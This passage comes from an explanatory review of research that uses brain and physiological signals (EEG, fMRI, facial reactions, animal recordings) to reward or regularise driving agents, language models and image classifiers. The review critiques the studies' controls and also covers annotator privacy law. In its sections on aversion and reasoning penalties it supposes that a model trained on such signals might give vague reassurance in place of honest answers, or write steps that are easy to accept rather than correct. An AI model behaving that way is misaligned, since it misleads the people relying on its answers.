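Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a similar penalty without recording human reactions. Whenever their agent met a catastrophe, such as losing a life in an Atari game, the software labelled the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. A "fear model" learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a state is dangerous. The software then multiplied this probability for the next state by a weight and subtracted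 the result from the value the agent was learning for an action.

Lipton and colleagues proved that an accurate fear model lowers the average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters dangerous states. With task rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty reduces the average reward by at most λε, where ε is the share of time that the best policy spends in dangerous states. If λ is 0.5 and ε is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. Because the fear model keeps learning from the agent's own experience, it depends less on the scenes that human drivers happened to encounter.

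An agent could learn about danger from human reactions without crashing, because people react to near misses and also before a crash. In one of McDuff and Kapoor's recordings, the driver's pulse began to weaken before the car hit a wall. Learning this way would be valuable on a real road, but less so in a simulator, where crashes do no harm and the software already has the distance and speed of every object.

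Researchers could test whether human reactions add anything by comparing two agents whose reward networks differ only in their training labels. One network would learn from human reactions and the other from an ordinary measure of danger, such as the time until a collision. Training a third network on human reactions randomly reassigned to different scenes would show how much an uninformative extra reward helps.

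### Brain responses to a braking car

Zhuang and colleagues recruited 32 people and analysed EEG from 20, excluding the rest for motion sickness or lack of engagement. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a car that braked at unpredictable moments. About 300 to 500 milliseconds after the car braked, their average EEG showed a positive wave called the P300, which Poole and Lee associate with surprise and attention. The wave was much larger when people had to brake than when software worked the pedals for them, so it depended on what the driver had to do as well as on what was happening ahead.

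The researchers called a response strong if the smoothed signal varied by more than 1.7 microvolts, a threshold that split the training data in half. A small network then predicted from a short sequence of images whether the response would be strong, and was right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But according to the supplement to *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, the researchers divided the recordings at random rather than by person, so the figure does not show how well the network would predict a new driver's responses. A network given only one image was still right 80% of the time, so most of the useful information was in the layout of the scene, perhaps in how close the other car was, rather than in movement.

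The agent controlled the accelerator and brake. At each step, it lost points equal to the predicted probability of a strong brain response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and was penalised for standing still. A further term rewarded it for staying one to two seconds behind the car in front and penalised other gaps, so the agent already had direct information about safe distances.

Zhuang and colleagues compared this agent with five others, training each five times and testing it in a different virtual town. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for collisions:

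| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Task reward with a limit on collisions | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| Human driving mixed into the agent's experience | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
| Starting from a copy of human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Reward model trained on human comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

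If the ± figures are standard deviations across the five runs, the predicted brain response clearly helped in the braking task, where the score was 63 points higher than with the task reward alone, a gain of almost four standard errors. The collision scores also show a benefit. If no route had more than one collision, about 60% of routes were collision-free with the brain signal and about 15% without it. In the left turn, the gain was 12 points, only about 1.2 standard errors. It is also unclear what the predicted response meant in the left turn, because Zhuang and colleagues define it by the braking of a car in front and describe their network as specific to that scenario.

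The evidence does not show that EEG is better than asking people. In the braking task, EEG beat human comparisons by 13 points, about 0.6 standard errors. Zhuang and colleagues call such comparisons time-consuming, and theirs took three people about 10 hours. But their EEG recordings for the braking task took about 8 hours (four six-minute sessions for each of the 20 people analysed), not counting the time needed to fit 64 electrodes.

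None of the five alternatives tests whether the reward network needed brain data. The simulator could calculate the time to collision, and Zhuang and colleagues trained the driving network to predict it as a side task. They could have trained the reward network on that quantity, with the same images and weight. If that agent had driven equally well, the EEG would have served only to detect a nearby car.

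### The same brain wave as a sign of interest

Zhuang and colleagues treated the P300 as a sign of difficulty and trained their agent to avoid it. *Towards personalized human AI interaction* (Shih, Jangraw and colleagues, 2017) treated the same wave as a sign of interest and rewarded a car for lingering near the objects that produced it. The wave shows that something has caught a person's attention, but in both studies the designers decided whether that was good or bad. *AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by the Sydney group, avoided this choice. It predicted where 20 drivers would look and used the predictions to guide which parts of the image the agent's network focused on, not to reward the agent.

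Shih and colleagues used recordings from an earlier experiment in which people travelled through virtual streets and counted objects from an assigned category, such as grand pianos. A classifier combined EEG, pupil dilation and looking time to estimate which objects had interested each person. Software then compared pictures of the objects, removed from the "interesting" group any that looked unlike the rest, and added similar objects the person had never seen.

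The agent controlled the speed of a car that followed another. It gained 1 point for staying between 5 and 60 metres behind, and lost 10 otherwise. It also gained 3 points for being near an object labelled interesting and lost 1 for being near one labelled uninteresting. The researchers trained an agent for each of ten people, and on average the agents kept interesting objects in view about 20% longer. With random labels, the difference was not significant.

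The method failed for two people because the system labelled 95% and 99% of the uninteresting objects as interesting. For the second of these people, an uninteresting object earned an average of

3 × 0.99 − 1 × 0.01 = 2.96

An interesting one earned 3, so the agent had almost no reason to treat them differently.

An ordinary label could have replaced the brain data here too. The experimenters had told people which objects to count, so an object was "interesting" if it belonged to a known category, which could have been specified by typing "piano". The brightness of each marker in the agent's input image already showed whether the object belonged to that category. The recordings determined only how often the reward was wrong. Nobody rode in the car that the agent drove. The results with random labels show that the agent needed informative feedback, but not that the feedback had to come from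 a brain. A better test would use objects that people find interesting for their own reasons and compare an agent trained on their brain recordings with one trained on their ratings.

### From a face to a reward

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2020) trained a network to predict the reward from the watcher's face instead of predicting the watcher's reaction from the scene. This network cannot be a hazard detector, because its only information about the scene comes through the person. However, someone must be present whenever the agent learns, so the method does not scale as well as predicting reactions from the scene.

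Cui and colleagues had seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watch a simulated taxi move around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The participants kept the money, so they had a reason to care how the taxi did. They were told that their reactions were being recorded for research, but were not asked to teach the taxi. Software extracted facial movements and head position from the video, and a network learned to predict from these which of the three amounts the taxi had just gained or lost.

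Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the faces alongside a version of the game that hid the objects' identities, and tried to rank the three types of object by reward. Each ranking scored between −1 for the reverse order and 1 for the correct order, with guessing averaging 0. The six averaged 0.21, and only one, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than guessing. The network also did significantly better than guessing when tested on recordings of the same 17 people, which the researchers had not used in training.

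Cui and colleagues then let the taxi learn from live reactions. It used the network's output to update its estimate of what each object was worth, and followed the policy that suited the most likely ranking of the objects. With nine of ten new watchers, it earned more than a taxi that moved at random. These watchers were unpaid friends of the researchers, and each watched a single episode at home. The network also worked to some extent when 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm sort rubbish. Its average scores ranked eight of the arm's movements fairly accurately, with a correlation of 0.70.

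The recordings also cast doubt on the use of smiles as a reward. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods gains, but smiles, though common, were not strongly associated with either. Cui and colleagues list the smile-based driving work among the studies that this result contradicts, but accept that the result may be specific to their experiment. Facial reactions differed little between losses of $1 and $5.

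The network learned from people only whether they had just won or lost money. A person who disliked how the taxi drove but was pleased with the fare would have supplied a training example labelled +6. Cui and colleagues did not compare facial reactions with deliberate feedback, but they expect facial reactions to be less informative over the same period and to require no effort from the person.

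## Brain signals in the training of language and image models

Developers of language and image models already pay annotators to judge the models' outputs. An annotator spends several seconds on one output at a time, so it is easier to match a brain response to its cause than with a fast-moving robot. Donoso, of the Lausanne company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, proposes recording annotators' brain activity as they judge outputs and training the model on both the recordings and the ratings. Donoso reports no experiment on this proposal, called "reinforcement learning from human brain". Two other teams have tested related ideas. One trained a small language model on preferences derived partly from EEG, and the other used EEG to decide when an image generator should try again.

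### A brain term in the training objective

Donoso adds a term for brain activity to the usual RLHF objective:

J = E[r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's output and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. B(x, y) is a number derived from the valuation signal of a person judging that output, and α sets its weight. The last term, averaged over outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler penalty from ordinary RLHF, and β sets its strength. E is the average over prompts and the model's outputs for them. The model is trained to maximise J.

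The policy with the highest J gives each output a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp[(r(x, y) + αB(x, y)) / β]

Suppose two answers have the same score and the same reference probability, but B is 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the first answer becomes exp(0.2 × 0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the second. Halving β would raise this to 7.4 times, so the influence of the brain signal depends on the ratio α/β. Only differences in B between answers to the same prompt matter, so if a question about a bereavement upsets the annotator and lowers B equally for every answer, the effect cancels out.

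During training, the model writes far more outputs than anyone can read, so B would usually have to come from a network that predicts the brain response. Donoso suggests starting with existing networks that predict brain activity, then adding EEG to rating sessions developers have already planned, and later combining EEG with fMRI. Like the networks that predicted a driver's fear, a network that predicts B is useful only if it learned something from the recordings that it would not have learned from cheaper labels, in this case ratings of the same outputs.

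fMRI is fast enough for a judgement about a whole answer. For judgements about single passages, Donoso prefers EEG or magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. An eye tracker could show which passage the annotator was reading at each moment, so that the model could learn which part of an answer caused a bad reaction.

Donoso also suggests uses in which the signal does not have to indicate approval. A confidence signal could set how much each rating counts. If weights were proportional to confidence, a comparison made with 0.2 confidence would count a quarter as much as one made with 0.8. A novelty signal could pick out unexpected outputs for further evaluation. Developers could also train the reward model to predict brain responses as well as ratings, in the hope of making it more robust. Or they could use signs of negative emotion as a penalty.

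These signals may be hard to separate. Some of the studies Donoso cites link the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to confidence as well as to value, so strong activity there might mean that an answer is good, or that the annotator is certain it is bad. Donoso proposes recording other regions at the same time to account for novelty, effort and similar influences. This is plausible with fMRI, but EEG mostly misses the deeper regions on Donoso's list. For confidence, a simpler option is to ask the annotator how sure they are.

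### Preferences from people reading film reviews

In the workshop paper *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) trained a language model on preferences that a decoder had estimated partly from EEG. They call the method cognitive preference optimisation (CPO). The recordings came from a public dataset of EEG and eye movements from 12 people who had read about 400 sentences from film reviews. The readers saw one sentence at a time and tried to work out whether its sentiment was positive, neutral or negative. They did not compare sentences or say which they preferred.

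Harada and Oseki derived the preferences from the sentences' existing sentiment labels (140 positive, 137 neutral and 123 negative). They paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and counted the positive sentence as the preferred one. A reader's EEG could therefore be used with a preference the reader didn't share, for example if they liked a scathing review more than a gushing one.

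The decoder was a language model with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B, modified to give each sentence a score. It received the text of the sentence and 840 numbers describing the EEG recorded while the reader looked at each word. Harada and Oseki trained it to score the preferred sentence higher and tested it on sentences that they had held back:

| Input to the decoder | Pairs ranked correctly |
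|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random numbers | 75.4% |

EEG raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points with one version of the decoder and by 2.5 points with a second. The random numbers made the decoder worse, so the improvement did not come just from having more inputs. But it may not have come from an emotional response. The EEG features depend on how long the reader looked at each word, so they may also reflect the word's length or difficulty. Testing the decoder with EEG from other sentences, or with the eye movements alone, would help separate these explanations.

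The decoder's rankings then served as training data for GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019 with 774 million parameters. Harada and Oseki used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. For a preferred text y₁ and a rejected text y₂, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))])

where σ (sigma) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred text more likely than the reference did, or the rejected text less likely. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of y₁ and halves that of y₂, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

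For comparison, Harada and Oseki trained one model on human ratings of sentiment and another on the text-only decoder's rankings. Only 47 sentences had suitable human ratings, so they limited all three models to the same 506 pairs. GPT-4o, a larger language model, judged which model's film reviews were more positive. The model trained with EEG did about as well as the other two, or slightly better.

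The comparison shows that an EEG-assisted decoder can supply usable training labels for this task. It does not show that the decoder saves any labelling, because the decoder was trained on sentiment labels. The text-only decoder produced a similar model without EEG. The task also gives little evidence of what people want from a language model. After training, the model often turned a negative opening into praise. In one example, a review that opens by doubting that anyone needs a 77-minute film on its subject continues with enthusiasm. That is a success if the aim is positive sentiment, but not for someone who wants help finishing a critical review.

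### Decoding satisfaction with images

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from people as they judged a model's outputs. Their Brain-LLM Interface Dataset contains 1,300 trials from ten healthy people with an average age of 21.5, who each judged 130 images. The images covered common weaknesses of image generators, such as drawing the wrong number of objects, as well as matters of taste.

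In each trial, the person read a prompt for five seconds, saw the image with the prompt for three seconds, and pressed a button for "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". The person then rated the image again, and Zhang and colleagues discarded trials in which the two ratings differed. They kept at most 50 trials with each rating per person, so that guessing would be right half the time. The most accurate decoder, which other researchers had pre-trained on a large collection of EEG, was right in 80.68% of trials. A much simpler classifier reached 77.85%. Accuracy was above chance for all ten people.

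Discarding inconsistent ratings removes the cases where people were unsure, which are probably the hardest to decode. People using the system on their own images would be unsure about some of them too, so accuracy would probably be lower.

The decoder used the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. People can start preparing a movement more than a second before they make it, so the decoder might have detected which button the person was about to press. Two findings count against this. Accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press and fell as the press approached. Removing the electrodes over the movement areas also reduced accuracy least, while removing the frontal electrodes reduced it most, to 75.88%. Response speed could still have helped the decoder. If people reject a bad image faster than they accept a good one, the two-second window covers an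 earlier part of their response to bad images than to good ones.

### Using EEG to decide when to try again

Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder while people looked at newly generated images. If it estimated the probability of satisfaction at 50% or more, the system kept the image. Otherwise, a model that processes both images and text compared the image with the original prompt, criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the generator produced a new image. The system could do this up to five times. It used the EEG only to decide whether to try again, so the image-and-text model had to work out what was wrong.

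This procedure changes no model weights, so one person's dissatisfaction does not improve the generator for the next person. It is a form of test-time scaling, which uses more computation when a model is running instead of training it further. Donoso cites the work as possible experimental support for using neural signals in alignment, but it does not test Donoso's formula, because no policy was trained on a brain signal.

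Five people said explicitly whether each final image satisfied them. With GPT-4o as the image generator, satisfaction rose from 64.76% for the first attempt to 92.38% for the final image. Satisfaction also rose with the other six generators.

Zhang and colleagues compare the final images only with the first attempts. Anyone who can replace bad images and keep good ones will do better than the first attempt, however they identify the bad ones. Suppose that each new image has a 65% chance of satisfying the person, regardless of what came before. With one retry after each failure, the success rate is

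0.65 + 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.88

With two retries it is about 96%. These figures assume that the system always knows when an image has failed, as it would if the person pressed a button. An EEG decoder sometimes keeps a bad image or discards a good one. The last column of this table gives the success rates to expect from up to five retries if the decoder is right 80.68% of the time for both good and bad images, and rewriting the prompt does nothing to improve them:

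| Image generator | First attempt, reported | Final image, reported | Final image, calculated without any benefit from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% |
| Wanx-v1 | 7% | 18% | 19% |
| Wan2.2-t2i-flash | 33% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 71% |
| Doubao-seedream-3-0 | 55% | 92% | 83% |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 92% | 88% |

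For GPT-4o, repeated attempts with a decoder of this accuracy would account for about 23 of the 28 percentage points gained. This calculation overestimates the effect of plain retries because it treats all prompts as equally hard, although a prompt that has failed once is more likely to fail again. The higher reported figures for several generators, especially Stable Diffusion XL, suggest that rewriting the prompts also helped, and rewriting could have improved the images without any EEG.

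The experiment lacked a control in which the same system retried equally often but at random. If rewriting does nothing, random retries should leave satisfaction with GPT-4o at about 65%, because they replace good images as readily as bad ones. If random retries reached 85%, most of the improvement would have come from rewriting. Another useful control would use a model to trigger retries. Zhang and colleagues already used software to score how well each image matched its prompt, and a low score could have triggered the next attempt. Recording EEG would be justified only if it worked better than that software.

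Zhang and colleagues argue that EEG must be guiding the improvement because people's ratings rose steadily over five rounds, which they contrast with random restarts. But ratings would also rise steadily under any rule that tends to keep good images and replace bad ones. The reported success rates are also inconsistent. An appendix puts the strongest generators at around 70–75%, whereas the main results give 55–65% for their first attempts and 92–95% for their final images.

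As with error decoders, the warnings become less reliable as failures become rarer. About seven in ten "unsatisfied" readings are correct when 65% of images are satisfactory, but only about one in four are correct when 92% of images are satisfactory.

### EEG or a button press

Button presses are a better source of this information than EEG for people who can make them. Zhang and colleagues used button presses as the correct answers when they trained and tested the decoder, so the decoder could at best match them. If the decoder makes random errors at its reported rate of about 19%, a learner would need roughly 2.7 times as many EEG judgements as button presses to tell two options apart equally well. A recording session of about an hour and a half produced at most 100 usable EEG trials per person, compared with 260 button presses, including repeat ratings.

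EEG would be more valuable to people who cannot press a button or speak, and Zhang and colleagues present their system as a step towards helping people with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually paralyses the body. These users might otherwise have a slow communication device or none at all, so a decoder that is right four times in five could be welcome. But all ten participants in the dataset were healthy, and the experimenters used the timing of the button press to choose which two seconds of EEG to analyse. A system for paralysed people would have to choose the window another way, such as by counting from the moment the image appears. It would also need another source of correct answers to calibrate the decoder for each user, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance without this calibration is still limited.

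Donoso proposes adding brain recordings to rating sessions, not replacing the ratings, and expects EEG to increase the cost of a session only "marginally". Donoso also suggests that EEG might allow annotators to give fewer or less detailed ratings. No experiment supports either expectation. Someone has to provide the headset, fit it, check the signal and calibrate the decoder, and annotators who work from home would need equipment or have to travel. fMRI would cost even more.

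The extra money could also buy more ratings. If EEG raised the cost of a session by 20%, a fair test would compare 1,000 ratings with EEG to 1,200 without. Developers could train a reward model on each set and see which better predicts the choices people make after taking time to think. This would apply the standard mentioned at the start, that brain data should be cheaper than behavioural data or provide something that behavioural data cannot. Neither Harada and Oseki's experiment nor Zhang's meets that standard for people who can give ratings.

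### What recorded annotators give away

Annotators choose what to reveal in a rating, but Donoso describes brain data as "an automatic and unfiltered product of human cognition" and calls for stronger consent procedures, with clear rules on privacy, security and ownership. The signals Donoso hopes to use include attention and effort. An employer with the same recordings could check how hard each annotator was working, or look for signs of disagreement that an annotator had decided not to voice. Brain recordings also differ from person to person, so removing an annotator's name may not make a recording anonymous.

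Donoso considers it an advantage that future discoveries could let researchers extract new information from old recordings. Annotators would therefore be agreeing to disclose information that nobody can yet specify. A developer could reduce this risk by calculating B and then deleting the recording, but would lose the later uses that Donoso has in mind. Withdrawing consent after training would also have limited effect, because deleting a recording does not remove its influence from the model. Participants in Zhang's study gave written consent to a single experiment that an ethics committee had approved, whereas an annotator who refuses to wear a headset might lose their job.

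US law only partly protects annotators whose brain signals are recorded. There is no comprehensive federal privacy law, and Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, notes that the Federal Trade Commission must judge unfair or deceptive uses of neural data case by case. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five state laws by mid-2026, in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. According to Collins (2026), in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, states have mainly extended consumer privacy laws, which were not designed for paid annotators. A California law aimed at employers, AB 1883, comes closer to covering them. It restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects nervous-system data, and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California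 governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* explains that the law covers measurements of both the central and peripheral nervous systems, so it could apply to pulse recordings as well as EEG. According to HR Dive, the law allows surveillance tools for safety purposes, sets a penalty for each violation, and does not count information inferred from non-neural data as neural data. A brain response that a network predicts from text alone would therefore probably fall outside that definition. It is less clear whether the law would treat a headset as surveillance when wearing it is part of the job.

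## Brain activity as a regulariser

Most of the agents described so far received a brain signal as part of their reward, so a misleading signal could change their objective. Engineers can instead use brain activity as a regulariser, which limits how an agent solves a task that has its own measure of success. They can subtract a decoded reaction, such as aversion, from the score of each output, or train a network so that its internal activity resembles recorded brain activity. The first method is mostly still a proposal, but researchers have tested the second several times, mainly in image recognition.

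### Penalising outputs that people find aversive

With a penalty, the score of an output y is

score(y) = r(y) − λA(y)

where r is the task reward, A is the decoded aversion on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one output has a reward of 2.0 and an aversion of 0.6, and another has a reward of 1.8 and an aversion of 0.1. At λ = 0.2, the scores are 1.88 and 1.78, so the agent still prefers the output with the higher reward. At λ = 0.6, they are 1.64 and 1.74, and it prefers the other. The choice flips when the difference in penalties, 0.5λ, exceeds the difference in rewards, 0.2, which happens once λ is above 0.4.

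Whether the flip is an improvement depends on what caused the aversion. If the output with the higher reward is a correct answer that insults the user, the penalty has worked as intended. But if that output is an honest answer about a poor medical prognosis and the alternative is vague reassurance, the penalty would make the agent less honest, even though the numbers are the same.

Donoso suggests using markers of negative emotion in this way when training language models, and lists the amygdala and insula among the regions to record. Donoso also links the amygdala to salience (how strongly something stands out), so a decoder that relied on amygdala activity might penalise striking answers as well as unpleasant ones.

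Writing the term as a penalty rather than a reward does not by itself make it safer. Replacing −λA with +λ(1 − A) adds λ to every output's score, so the ranking stays the same. The two versions differ only when the agent can prolong or shorten the task, as with Kim's reward of 1 − p.

A threshold makes a bigger difference. If only aversion above 0.5 counts, the output with an aversion of 0.6 loses 0.1λ and the other loses nothing, so the choice flips only when λ exceeds 2. The decoder then only has to recognise strong aversion, and it does not affect the ranking of outputs that provoke mild reactions.

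The driving study by Zhuang and colleagues is the closest experiment to this proposal, although it penalised a brain response that indicates surprise and attention rather than aversion.

### Penalising unreliable reasoning

Donoso proposes a second penalty for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A person would read a step of the reasoning while a scanner or headset recorded their brain activity, and training would make the model less likely to write steps that produced signs of doubt. Donoso calls this "chain of thought from human brain". The model is trained to maximise

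J = E[r(x, h, z) − β log(π(z|x, h) / π_ref(z|x, h)) − γB(x, h, z)]

Here x is the problem, h is the reasoning so far and z is a possible next step. The reward r comes from a model of which steps people prefer, and the β term is the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty. B is a brain signal that indicates an unreliable step, and γ is its weight (not a discount factor). If γ and β are both 0.1, a step becomes about half as likely (exp(−0.7) ≈ 0.5) relative to an equally rated step whose B is 0.7 lower.

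The signal could also help the model decide when to go back. If B is high for almost every possible next step, the mistake probably lies earlier in the reasoning, and Donoso suggests returning to the previous step. When the signal indicates intermediate reliability, the model could work on the doubtful point as a separate sub-problem.

It is uncertain whether any brain signal measures reliability well enough for this. Donoso names three regions of the frontal lobes as sources and describes one of them, the anterior cingulate cortex, as combining information about rewards, errors and conflict. A valid step that is unfamiliar or hard to follow might therefore raise B. A fluent mistake that the reader missed would leave B low, so the model could learn to write steps that are easy to accept rather than correct.

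Donoso also acknowledges that people can spend hours or days on a difficult problem, while recording sessions are much shorter. Signals from short puzzles may not apply to the long problems where such a model would be most useful. Donoso reports no experiment on this formula.

### Borrowing from the visual cortex

An early attempt to train a system with brain recordings used them to adjust how much the system learned from each example. Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2018), in *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, used fMRI recordings of one person who had looked at 1,386 photographs. From activity in the higher visual areas, they calculated a probability c that the person was looking at, for example, an animal. When training an image classifier, they multiplied the penalty for an error on each photograph by 1 + c, so photographs with a high c counted up to twice as much. The trained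 classifier needed no brain data to classify new photographs.

Accuracy improved for all four categories: people, animals, buildings and food. As one would expect, data from a brain region that responds to bodies helped with people, and data from a region that responds to places helped with buildings. The gains were larger with older, hand-designed image features than with features from a neural network. Fong and colleagues suggest that the network's features already contained some of the information in the brain data.

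Later work changed the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that each layer produces for an image. A recording also provides a list of numbers, one for each neuron, but researchers cannot compare the lists entry by entry because no unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron. They can compare patterns of similarity instead. Suppose that a monkey's neurons respond to a cat and a dog with a similarity of 0.8, and to a cat and a car with a similarity of 0.1, while the network's figures are 0.4 and 0.5. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences:

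(0.4 − 0.8)² + (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.32

Training reduces the penalty by making the network represent the cat more like the dog and less like the car.

Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, applied this penalty with recordings of 392 neurons in the primary visual cortex of three anaesthetised monkeys. The network learned to sort small pictures into 100 categories. The monkeys had seen 270 photographs that were not among those pictures, so the researchers could reuse old recordings without labelling them. Accuracy rose modestly. It was highest when the penalty was a tenth as large as the classification term, and larger weights reduced it. Random numbers with the same mean and variance as the monkey data also improved accuracy, so the benefit did not depend on how the monkeys' neurons had responded to particular images.

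The case for using real recordings is stronger for robustness. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at 5,100 greyscale images. Because single responses were noisy, they trained a network to predict the responses and used its predictions to calculate how similar the responses to different images were. They then trained an image classifier to match these similarities while it learned to sort pictures into ten categories. On the noisiest test pictures, it was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for an ordinary classifier, and it was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary classifier on clean pictures. Using the raw recordings instead of the predictions did not produce the same benefit.

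Li and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image that people hardly notice but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The more an image has to change before the classifier fails, the more robust the classifier is. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) used a more flexible method to match a classifier's activity to the monkey recordings. Two small networks reduced the recordings and the classifier's activity to ten numbers each, and training maximised the correlation between the two sets. This allowed the method to ignore noisy neurons.

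Both teams repeated their experiments with shuffled brain data, which keep the overall statistics of the recordings but break the link between responses and images:

| Test | No brain data | Shuffled | Real | Share of the gain achieved with shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse data: largest change to any pixel needed to fool the classifier (median) | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0034 | About half |
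| Mouse data: overall size of change needed to fool the classifier (median) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | About half |
| Monkey data: accuracy on ordinary pictures | 47.4% | About 51.9% | 52.3% | About nine-tenths |

Much of the benefit therefore came from having an extra target with suitable statistics. Real monkey data made the classifier more resistant to attack than shuffled data did, but Pirlot and colleagues used a simple attack that later researchers working with the mouse data consider weak. The protection was also small in absolute terms. A classifier trained directly on adversarial images withstood changes of 0.029 to any pixel, more than eight times what the mouse-trained classifier could withstand.

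The gain in accuracy was also smaller when Pirlot and colleagues used ResNet-50, a deeper and more accurate classifier. The best setting raised accuracy from 68.1% to 68.6%, and stronger settings reduced it below 68.1%.

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023), some of the same researchers investigated why the mouse data helped. They combined the coarse shapes of one picture with the fine detail of another, and found that the mouse-trained classifier relied more on the coarse shapes than an ordinary classifier did. Random noise and adversarial changes mostly affect fine detail, so a classifier that relies less on detail is harder to fool.

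The mouse-trained classifier's preference for coarse shapes probably came from the mice's poor eyesight. In these experiments, neurons in the mouse visual cortex responded best to patterns with about 2.7 light-dark cycles across the picture, compared with 16.3 for monkeys. When Li and colleagues blurred pictures before giving them to an ordinary classifier, it was about as robust as classifiers that other researchers had specially trained for robustness. They left the mouse-trained classifier out of that comparison because it worked in greyscale. A monkey-trained classifier had a weaker preference for coarse shapes, so blurring may not explain all of the benefit there.

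Donoso cites experiments from 2025 in which brain recordings from as few as six or eight people improved models of speech or language. Another project trained vision models on artificial fMRI data from a network that predicts brain responses. Using artificial data avoids the cost of scanning more people.

### Brain2Model

Gallo Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain2Model Transfer*, extended the matching of internal activity to decision-making. Their networks minimise

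L_total = (1 − α)L_task + αL_transfer

L_task measures errors on the task, L_transfer measures the mismatch between the network and the brain, and α sets the balance between them. Gallo Aquino and colleagues calculate the mismatch in two ways, depending on whether the network trains on the same examples that people saw.

If it does, they use a contrastive loss, which is low when the brain's response to an input is more similar to the network's representation of that input than to its representations of other inputs. For input i, the loss is

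L_i = −log[exp(S_ii) / Σ_j exp(S_ij)]

where S_ij is the similarity between the brain's response to input i and the network's representation of input j, divided by a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes them. Suppose there are three inputs, the similarities are 0.5 for the correct match and 0.3 and 0.2 for the others, and the constant is 0.1. The loss is

−log[exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(3) + exp(2))] ≈ 0.17

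If the three similarities were equal, the loss would be log 3 ≈ 1.10.

If the network trains on examples other than the scenes people saw, Gallo Aquino and colleagues also show it those scenes and use a latent loss. This is the average squared difference between the numbers in the network's representation and the corresponding numbers from the brain.

The test of the contrastive version used recordings from six epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. The patients watched a sequence of images and pressed one button for the current target and another for anything else. The target alternated between two images, switching each time the patient correctly identified it. The electrodes recorded 371 neurons over 17 sessions, and software reduced the activity in each session to seven numbers per moment. A network with a matching layer of seven units then learned the task from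 the same 6,800 steps the patients had completed.

The networks with a brain term learned faster at every value of α tested, from 0.02 to 0.2. At α = 0.02, accuracy on new sequences averaged 98.7% over ten training runs, compared with 96.7% over ten runs without brain data, so the network made fewer than half as many errors. This result was the best of ten settings, but it would remain significant after correcting for that choice (reported p < 0.001). Replacing the brain data with random noise made the network less accurate than using no extra target.

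Random noise is a weak baseline, however, because it lacks the structure of real recordings. The software that reduced the recordings to seven numbers used each moment's position within a step as a guide, so those numbers may mostly have encoded the time since the image appeared. If so, a simple clock signal might have helped the network as much. Shuffling the recordings between steps while preserving their timing within each step would test this.

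For the latent version, nine people drove a virtual car through fog while wearing a 64-channel EEG cap. Gallo Aquino and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of driving scenes into 64 numbers and then reconstruct the pictures. They also trained it to make these numbers match the voltages at the 64 electrodes when people saw similar scenes. Again, the networks learned faster with the brain term. At α = 0.1, the reconstruction error fell about 11%, from 0.080 to 0.071. Seven of the ten settings gave a significant improvement, and using random noise in place of EEG gave worse results.

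These averages leave out 5 of the 110 training runs, in which the error grew out of control and did not recover. Gallo Aquino and colleagues attribute this instability to the latent method, so excluding the runs makes the method look more dependable than it was.

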